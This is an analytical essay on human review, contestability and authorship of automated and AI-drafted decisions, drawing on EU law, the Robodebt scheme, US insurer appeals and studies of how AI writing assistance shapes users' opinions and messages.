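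The hotline shows that Green's first step doesn't hold everywhere. His second step is hard to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have adopted if they couldn't promise oversight. Some might have run with no human check. But his proposal doesn't depend on either step being true in every case, because an agency whose reviewers are good at catching errors should be able to show it.

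### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, made fatal errors. Much of the public discussion concerned pilot error, but Elish draws attention to the automation that had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

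A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note could be in a similar position. If the note contains a wrong dose, the signature makes the doctor the obvious person to blame, although the hospital chose the software and decided how many notes the doctor had to sign in an hour.

Operators are sometimes at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's concept helps separate the question of whether the driver did wrong from the question of whether the driver should have been the only one held responsible.

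The four conditions help to answer the second. If moral responsibility requires the power to intervene, access to the facts and self-control, a hospital can't make a doctor responsible simply by adding a signature box. It would have to give the doctor the time and information for a real check, and it would share responsibility for any failure it could have prevented.

Assigning blame to reviewers may not make them more careful either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and did less to cause the crash than those who had a choice. If doctors feel the same way about notes they have no time to check, they won't feel responsible for catching a wrong dose, even if the hospital can blame them for it.

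## Challenging a decision after it has been made

A reviewer can miss a mistake that is obvious to the person it affects. A benefits claimant knows she had no work in March, even if the office's records suggest otherwise. If the decision is contestable, she can challenge it and have it changed.

People often need an explanation before they can challenge a decision, but an explanation is not enough. Suppose a bank tells a man that it refused his loan because he earns €18,000 a year, when he really earns €28,000. He can't correct the mistake unless somebody at the bank will look at his payslips and reconsider. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its output, from a justification, which defends the output by some outside standard, such as the law. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explains that challengers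 need both because they are trying to show that a decision was wrong, and a description of how the system works doesn't settle that.

Contestability also differs from oversight by staff. Reviewers work for the deployer and mostly see what is on file. The person affected by a decision can bring new facts, and may object to a rule that the reviewers are applying correctly.

A complaint that has no effect doesn't count as challenging a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Most of the platforms let people appeal against the removal of their posts, but some of the 230 users who appealed never got a reply.

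### Experts who question and subjects who appeal

Researchers have used the word "contestability" for two different activities. A radiologist may ask software why it marked part of a scan and tell it that the mark is wrong. A patient may ask an insurer to reverse its refusal to pay for the scan. Lyons and colleagues call work on the radiologist's problem "designing for contestability" and work on the patient's problem "designing for contestation".

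The radiologist's questions are a form of correction, and they may not help the patient. The patient may not need to interact with the software. She needs enough information to make a case, and a process that can change the outcome.

Lyons and colleagues suggest modelling the process for challenging AI decisions on administrative law, which governs decisions by public officials. Their example is Australia, where people affected by a decision are told about it and how to challenge it, and can ask for a statement of reasons. In a *merits review*, the reviewer looks at the facts again and can make a new decision. In a *judicial review*, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. If it wasn't, the court can order the original decision-maker to decide again.

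If an organisation handles an appeal by running the same model on the same data, the applicant will normally get the same answer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research in which people thought an appeal fairer if a new decision-maker heard it, and less fair if it was slow or costly. But perceived fairness is an imperfect guide to how well appeals work, since people might rate a courteous hearing quite highly even if such hearings never changed a decision.

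Keeping a decision-making method secret can prevent people from effectively appealing its results. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and used the scores in deciding to dismiss some of them. The company that designed EVAAS treated its method as a trade secret. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that they couldn't meaningfully challenge a score they had no way to check. In 2017 a federal judge let that claim go forward, and the district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers couldn't verify.

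### Contestable AI by design

In what Alfrink and colleagues call "contestable AI by design", people can challenge a system throughout its life, including while developers are still building it. A contestable system is "open and responsive to human intervention". It also creates a *procedural relationship* between decision subjects and the people who control the system, in which each side can put arguments to the other and get a response.

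Their framework lists five features of such a system. It has built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people influence automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that decision subjects or outsiders can use to scrutinise it. The framework also lists six practices for developers:

- building in safeguards from the start
- involving people who disagree with one another
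- checking quality during development
- checking quality after launch
- planning for risks
- accepting oversight by third parties

Alfrink and colleagues drew these from a review of mostly theoretical research. They applied the framework to camera cars in Amsterdam before anyone had validated it.

One city enforces parking rules with cars that read number plates and check a national register to see whether the driver of each parked car has paid or has a permit. If the driver doesn't pay within five minutes, a person checks four photos for an exception, such as someone unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photos, and a third-party service will object on the driver's behalf for free.

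This is a good way to contest a fine, but it isn't designed for a resident who objects to the cars themselves, or to the city's use of them to gather data for parking policy. Alfrink and colleagues made a film about an imaginary camera car designed to be contestable and discussed it with 17 of the city's civil servants. The interviews revealed several obstacles. The residents who take part may not represent everyone else, and new channels for dispute have to fit with the city's existing democratic ones. The city would also need more capacity to develop and run AI responsibly.

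### How a counter-argument can change an outcome

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the software itself should be able to process a challenge. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Under a common rule, an argument is accepted if nothing attacks it or if every argument that attacks it has been rejected, and it is rejected if any argument that attacks it is accepted.

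Their example is a bank whose model refuses loans to people who have taken career breaks. The exchange could go like this:

- *Argument A (the bank):* The applicant has had a career break, so the bank should refuse the loan.
- *Argument B (the applicant):* The employer encouraged the break for training, so the break should not count.

If A is the only argument, it stands and the bank refuses the loan. B is an argument against A, and there is no argument against B, so B stands, A falls and the bank grants the loan. If the bank then showed that the employer had no record of any training, B would fall and A would stand again, unless the applicant could answer this new argument.

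The applicant in this exchange contests a single output. Leofante and colleagues also want people to be able to contest the reasoning behind an output, or the whole model. Someone who learns of the rule about breaks could object that it is biased against people who take parental leave. The bank could then rewrite the rule so that later applicants wouldn't have to appeal.

Many existing explanations of AI decisions are poorly suited to helping people challenge them. One popular kind tells applicants what they would have to change to get a different result, such as having no career breaks. Leofante and colleagues point out that this ignores the possibility that the decision was wrong.

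The bank's model in the example consists of three readable rules. Connecting this kind of argument to a large neural network would take a lot of engineering, as the paper acknowledges, and would require explanations that reflect how the network really works. Someone also has to decide which counter-arguments count. If the bank doesn't accept parental leave as a reason, the applicant gains little from being able to state it.

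### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

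Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Courts have made this harder. In 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating certain drivers' accounts.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would not count as having made a decision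 and the lender couldn't explain the score. The court did not say exactly how heavily a lender must rely on the score.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case involving the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

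Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this covers cases where a person really did decide, such as a manager who rejects a job applicant after seeing a low AI ranking. But Article 86 doesn't give the applicant a way to change the decision, so they would need to rely on other law, such as discrimination law. The right is unlikely to help many people before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

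Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. The proposal also said that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had dropped the change to the article's structure. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

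The point about contracts may have survived, however, because a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) appears to keep it in the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains how to read the rest. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it was until the two sides agree on a new law. If the point about contracts becomes law, companies will find it easier to automate decisions such as credit checks, and more people will depend on the right to contest them.

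### Why most errors can survive a good appeals process

Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals, and 80% of these 200 appeals succeed. The appeals put right 160 errors, or 8% of the total, and the other 1,840 stand. (This leaves out appeals by people whom the office was right to refuse.)

The 80% success rate describes only the people who appealed. The share of all errors that appeals correct is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%. If every appeal succeeded, the share would rise to only 10%, correcting another 40 errors. Doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would correct another 160. Correcting half the errors at the current success rate would require 62.5% of the wrongly refused people to appeal.

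A high success rate for appeals is therefore weak evidence that people are protected. It may even be a bad sign, because it suggests that the office is making careless decisions. The rate doesn't show how careless they are, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

### Appeals against US health insurers

The figures for Medicare Advantage are close to the invented ones. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, and private insurers run the Medicare Advantage plans. Patients often need the insurer's approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health research organisation, insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore changed the outcome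 of about 9% of refusals, or roughly 380,000.

The share of errors that appeals corrected is much harder to determine. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a document missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may not have made a mistake. Nobody has checked the 3.6 million refusals that went unchallenged. If they were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, appeals corrected only about one error in nine.

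That is probably too pessimistic. A 2022 review by the inspector general of the US health department found that 13% of a sample of requests refused in June 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the 2024 refusals were wrong. Even if every successful appeal had corrected one of them, around 150,000 would have remained uncorrected.

On these assumptions, the share of errors that are never corrected could be from about 30% to almost 90%. Regulators could narrow that range by having independent doctors regularly check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

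KFF's figures don't show how many refusals involved AI. The best-known dispute over AI in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, alleging that it relied on the tool's estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. After UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care, his family paid for it for about a year, until he died.

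The families' complaint said that only around 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that patients won about 90% of their appeals. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than 2 in every 1,000 refusals. The complaint treated the 90% as the tool's error rate, but so few people appealed that their success rate is weak evidence of how often the tool was wrong.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only guides the people who make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them, but allowed claims for breach of contract to continue. The judge also excused the families from finishing Medicare's own appeals process before suing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists the case as ongoing and notes that UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose about the algorithm.

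### Robodebt

The Australian government kept a faulty system running for four years while people successfully challenged its results one at a time. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple automation and no machine learning. From 2015, the benefits department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If it lacked fortnightly figures from employers, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

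Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system counted her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. She would get a letter about a debt she didn't owe, and would have to disprove it, if necessary with payslips from several years earlier.

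#### The routes that failed

People could ask the department to review a debt. If they found their payslips, staff might reduce or cancel the debt, but this did not stop the department from averaging other people's incomes.

People issued with debts could also go to an independent tribunal for a merits review. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and Carney decided several more cases the same way that year. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and they did not bind the department in other cases. The government could have appealed, which would have led to a public ruling, but it chose not to and went on issuing debts.

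The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can look into systemic problems, investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements such as clearer letters, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, and that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging was unlawful.

#### The route that worked

Victoria Legal Aid took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019, first on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The department reduced her debt to zero once the case was under way, which left little for the court to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay her supposed debt. In November 2019, about a week after saying it would stop raising debts by averaging alone, the government conceded the case, and the court declared that Amato's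 debt was not valid.

A class action followed. Under a settlement the court approved in 2021, the government paid A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding about A$751 million and dropping its claims to about A$1.76 billion in debts. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Australia already had the appeals system that Lyons and colleagues recommend as a model. They warn that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal systemic faults, and that bodies such as the Ombudsman should look for them. In Robodebt, Carney found the fault in an individual case, but the government could lose such cases privately and keep the rule. The Ombudsman reviewed the whole scheme but didn't stop it. The court cases worked because they put the rule itself before a judge in public, and because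 Victoria Legal Aid could bring another case when the government gave way in the first.

### How organisations resist challenges

Organisations often use the tactic of cancelling one person's debt while keeping the system. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and other algorithms, including cuts to home care in Arkansas and protests against data centres. They collected 87 possible cases from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news, and kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They stopped adding cases when further ones no longer showed anything new. One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher about 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had lacked some of the evidence.

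Organisations responded in six main ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some patients got more hours of home care, when nearly half had suffered substantial cuts |
| Restrict the challenge | Arkansas argued that patients had to finish the agency's own process before going to court |
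| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the algorithm for the UK's 2020 A-level grades "robust" |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Make small concessions or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit |

Pi and colleagues treat blaming the human operator as a way of defending the algorithm. They give UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as an example and connect it to Elish's moral crumple zone.

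Some organisations gave way quickly. The dispute over A-level grades ended within the year, as did one over an algorithm that Stanford University used to allocate COVID-19 vaccines. In both cases the harm was plain, people could easily trace it to a decision by the organisation, and there was a simple alternative, such as teachers' grades in the UK. Lock-in weakens people's powers here too, because an organisation that has closed its fallback service will find it harder to give in to a challenge, even a justified one.

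The Idaho dispute has lasted more than 14 years. The state refused to reveal the formula it had used to cut people's care, and those affected argued that this denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that challengers should plan for enforcement as a separate stage, because winning in court doesn't guarantee change.

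All 43 disputes became public, so the sample leaves out people who gave up quietly and organisations that fixed a mistake as soon as they heard about it. The study is good evidence that these tactics exist, but it can't show how common they are or how often they work.

### Individual appeals and collective challenges

An individual appeal is better when a mistake concerns one person, such as a wrong income figure, or when someone needs a quick answer. A collective challenge can achieve far more when many errors have the same cause.

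In the benefits office example, individual appeals corrected 160 of the 2,000 errors. Suppose 1,500 of those errors came from a single faulty rule. If a group got the rule overturned and the office reopened every refusal that relied on it, that would correct all 1,500. Individual appeals would correct 40 of the remaining 500, bringing the total to 1,540, or 77%.

Collective challenges can also help people who never appeal. People often object that appeals favour those with time and money, which is a fair criticism of individual appeals. Suppose half of the 2,000 wrongly refused people are well off and half are poor, and 16% of the well-off group appeal but only 4% of the poor group do. The overall appeal rate is still 10%, but at the same 80% success rate, appeals correct 128 errors for the well-off group and 32 for the poor one. Lack of information also discourages people from appealing.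 In Myers West's survey, 245 people had not appealed, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no reply.

But without appeals, those 32 people would be worse off and no other poor claimant would gain. It makes more sense to reduce the effort of appealing, as Amsterdam's free objection service does. AI tools that draft appeal letters may also help, but an office that receives ten times as many letters may be tempted to have software answer them.

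Collective challenges need funding, and somebody has to notice the pattern, which is difficult when each person gets a private letter. They can take years and may bring each person little. The first Robodebt settlement provided an average of less than A$300 per person in compensation, not counting refunds. A group may also accept money when some members would rather have got rid of the system, and a group that objects to a technical standard may have no obvious place to take its challenge.

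Organisations can get some of the benefits of a collective challenge without a lawsuit by treating successful appeals as evidence that similar decisions may also be wrong. An office that has lost several appeals over the same rule should recheck every other case in which it applied that rule, and publish the appeal decisions so that outsiders can see the pattern. If Australia's government had been required to do this, it might have stopped averaging incomes in 2017, more than two years before the Amato case.

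## Who is the author of what the system drafts

People who appeal against a decision usually want to know the reasons for it. An official who wrote the refusal letter can normally give those reasons, but one who approved an AI system's draft may know only that the letter looked right.

An author must both decide what an output says and be able to give their own reasons for it. A student who copies a friend's essay and learns to defend it is not its author, because the student didn't decide what it says. Nor is a minister the author of a policy picked by tossing a coin, because the minister has no reasons to give for it.

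### Responsibility, copyright and the power to edit

The person who signs a document is often legally responsible for it, even if they didn't write it. A doctor may have to answer in court for a signed note that the system drafted entirely. This is how reviewers end up in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for the errors of a system they had little control over.

Copyright concerns who owns the wording. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) treats copyright as related to the question of who the author is, but the two questions can have different answers. For example, a hospital may own the copyright in a doctor's notes, but only the doctor can explain why a note recommends a scan.

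People who have the power to edit a draft may not use it. For example, a doctor may leave a draft unchanged even when free to rewrite all of it.

### Four doctors and the same note

Suppose the hospital group's scribe drafts a note about a patient with headaches. Four doctors each sign a good note, but they produce it in different ways.

The first doctor signs without reading. This doctor is not the author, and the note's accuracy doesn't change that.

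The second doctor edits closely, correcting a dose and deleting something the patient never said. This is the hardest of the four cases. If the doctor checks only whether each sentence is true, the doctor is correcting, and the system's draft has still determined that the note covers the headaches and omits the divorce the patient mentioned on the way out. If the doctor also considers what the note ought to cover, and would have started again if the draft had covered the wrong things, the doctor is an author who began from a draft. Both kinds of editing can leave identical changes, so asking the doctor why something was left out is a better way to tell them apart.

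Walton is more generous to the second doctor. In Walton's medical example, a physician checks an AI draft against what happened in the room, corrects it and signs it. Walton still considers the physician the author because the medical profession set the standards and the physician applied them to this patient. This argument works well for a medication list, since the profession largely settles what belongs in one, but less well for the doctor's impression of the patient, where two good doctors might write quite different things.

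The third doctor dictates the content and lets the system phrase it, and is the author even if the system supplies every word, much as an executive was the author when a secretary worded a letter for him or her. But phrasing can change the meaning. "The patient denies drinking" sounds more suspicious than "the patient doesn't drink", so the doctor still has to read the result.

The fourth doctor accepts a correct draft that they could not have written. Perhaps it suggests a rare cause of headaches that the doctor has never heard of. The doctor signs because the system is usually right, which may be a good reason to trust the system but isn't a reason for the diagnosis. A doctor who reads about the condition, checks the patient's symptoms against it and then decides to keep the suggestion becomes an author of that part of the note.

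Doctors rely on specialists in much the same way, and this is generally accepted. But a family doctor will write that the neurologist suspects a particular condition, and anyone who wants the reasons can ring the neurologist. The fourth doctor's signature, by contrast, suggests that the reasons are the doctor's own.

Having no author for a routine billing code does little harm. Authorship matters more when another doctor, a court or the patient is likely to ask later why the document contains what it does.

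### Control without authorship

Walton argues that a person can have full control over a decision and still not author it. The main example is a recruiter whose firm uses AI to rank job applicants. The system learned from the firm's past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can say exactly who approved each choice. But the product the firm bought already contained a definition of "high performer", and nobody at the firm decided what the term should mean or whether that meaning suits the job.

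The usual standard for such systems is *meaningful human control*, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it with two tests: a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who properly understands it. Walton thinks the hiring system could pass both, because it responds to the firm's stated aims and people at the firm understand what it does. Both tests concern how people relate to a system working within a *frame*, meaning the aims and standards that determine what counts as a good answer, but neither requires anyone to have chosen that frame.

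On this account, authorship requires someone to exercise judgment at five points:

- what the system is for
- what standard its outputs must meet
- how people check each output
- whether to act on it
- the final form that goes out in someone's name

People can settle the first two in advance for many decisions, but the other three come up each time. Someone must have actually considered whether to use the frame; being willing to defend it if asked is not enough. A firm that debated the supplier's definition of merit and adopted it unchanged for this job would meet this requirement.

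A defender of meaningful human control could reply that the hiring system already fails that standard, because a system with a biased definition of merit isn't responding to the *relevant* reasons. Walton answers with a less controversial case, a system that sorts customer support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone agrees on what escalation means, so the frame is sound, but the operator simply follows the order on the screen and decides nothing.

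This example shows that control and authorship are different. It also shows that a lack of authorship can be harmless, since a sensible queue wrongs nobody. Authorship matters more when a frame turns out to be bad. Walton expects the recruiter to be blamed, as the last person to handle the decision and the easiest to replace. The firm can then dismiss the recruiter and give the same system to a successor.

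Walton founded Surmado, a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, and is a named inventor on a patent application for a product that applies some of the paper's design ideas. The paper discloses both interests and the use of AI models to help draft it, and Walton accepts that the criticism also applies to Surmado's work. These interests are a reason for caution about the claim that good design can support authorship, but they have little bearing on the distinction between control and authorship, which readers can test on their own examples.

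### Forms and junior staff framed decisions too

The best objection is that people have always made decisions framed by others. A hospital form with a box for smoking and none for loneliness influences every consultation. A minister who chooses among three options in a briefing depends on the junior official who left out the fourth. If these decisions also lacked an author, AI may not be the problem, or the standard for authorship may be too strict for ordinary work.

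Walton agrees that the failure is old, but replies that AI makes it much easier to spread frames nobody has examined, and harder to notice when people accept them. The standard is also achievable, because a profession can examine its own frame once and its members can then adopt it.

That answers the charge of strictness better than it answers the comparison with forms, but an AI scribe does differ from both a form and a junior official. A printed form has the same questions for everyone, so a critic can point to the missing one, and the minister can ask the junior official about the fourth option. What an AI scribe includes varies from patient to patient, and nothing in the note shows what it left out. On the other hand, a hospital can run a scribe on a thousand recorded consultations and count its omissions, which would be much harder to do with junior doctors.

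Doctors used templates and copied text from old notes long before AI scribes arrived. Anyone who says that AI has reduced authorship should compare AI scribes with those habits, rather than assume that doctors used to write every sentence from scratch.

### Doctors who send drafted messages

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. In a 2025 simulation, researchers asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 such drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each error got past at least 65% of the doctors, and that all but one doctor sent at least one message with an error in it.

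For each of the four messages, between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent the draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors per message must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Editing is therefore poor evidence that someone has thought about what a message needs to say.

The most serious error concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft gave general advice about a stomach virus, which answered the wrong question even if every statement in it was true. Most of the doctors went along with the draft, and only five noticed the problem. Automation bias probably explains part of this, as 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

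The sample was tiny, the patients were fictitious, and no group wrote replies unaided, so some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Clinicians at work also seem much less willing to use drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, based on computer logs, that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real clinics, where staff nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

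Some of that reluctance may reflect the quality of the drafts. Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with what doctors had written in 146,000 conversations. The drafts were often too long and left out follow-up questions, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. A missing question may be the most important part of a doctor's reply. If the drafts get better, clinicians will probably use more of them, and the simulation may become a better guide to what happens.

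### What rephrasing changes

The third doctor supplies the content and leaves the wording to the system. The best evidence on how much difference that makes comes from political writing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

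Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better. They had already put their views into words by then, which should have made it easier to notice any difference between those views and the AI paragraph.

Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated both versions. With AI, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and their political views seemed 4.5 points more extreme. Their writing also seemed 23.4 points more informative. Most writers liked the idea of seeming clearer or better informed, but they generally objected to seeming more extreme.

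The changes were smaller when the writer had given the model a full paragraph. Across 20 measures, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points when the model was told to improve the text and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. A doctor who gives a scribe three bullet points may therefore have less control over the impression a note makes than one who dictates a full account.

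In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they edited and accepted AI text about as often as before. The researchers then had a model produce several drafts and used software to pick the one predicted to best preserve the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the selected drafts also came across as less clear and confident. A company that sells writing software therefore has little reason to select drafts this way.

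Participants had no stake in these paragraphs, and people may edit more carefully when their job depends on the result. Still, in a game with real money, readers entrusted slightly more to AI-assisted writers. They also found AI-assisted arguments slightly more persuasive. Both effects were larger when the AI had changed readers' impressions more.

### When suggestions become the writer's own opinion

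An AI system can also influence the reasons a writer gives. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

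Later experiments with 2,582 people found the same effect on other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who used the biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced. The study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also found that the assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, and that warning people before or after they wrote made no difference.

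Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* (2026) while showing them replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant's suggestions appeared when a writer paused, typically after two seconds. Writers often hadn't worked out what they thought by then, so they judged the suggestion and built on it instead of looking further for their own ideas. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

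These researchers deliberately used one-sided assistants, so an ordinary product might have a weaker effect. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the changes lasted. But together the experiments make it harder to tell whether someone is an author, because a person may sincerely give a reason they picked up from a suggestion a minute ago.

Walton's partial answer is that nobody invents all their reasons. People absorb opinions from parents and newspapers, and can still make those opinions their own by thinking about them and being ready to change their minds. That seems right, but people can't easily reconsider an influence they haven't noticed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Doctors and officials could likewise note their main points before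 opening a draft.

### Messages that people regret sending

People also let AI write personal messages, and an accurate message can still be one the sender would never have chosen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic.) They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values.

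When the risk concerned people's actions, Claude most often supplied a complete script. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and received finished messages, including emojis, along with advice on how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. A few later told Claude that they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 such cases a day. They think their figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. But when cases are this rare, a few false alarms by the classifier could also make the figure too high.

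Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Among conversations that users had rated, it also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A hospital or public office therefore shouldn't treat staff satisfaction with AI drafts as a sign that staff are still deciding what the drafts say.

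The study is mainly about private life, but one of its hypothetical examples also applies to public decisions. In it, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks AI to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates their position and they submit it anyway, the authority receives an opinion that nobody holds.

### Who wrote the police report?

Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and then exports it. A report can affect whether prosecutors charge someone, and defence lawyers may question the officer about it months later.

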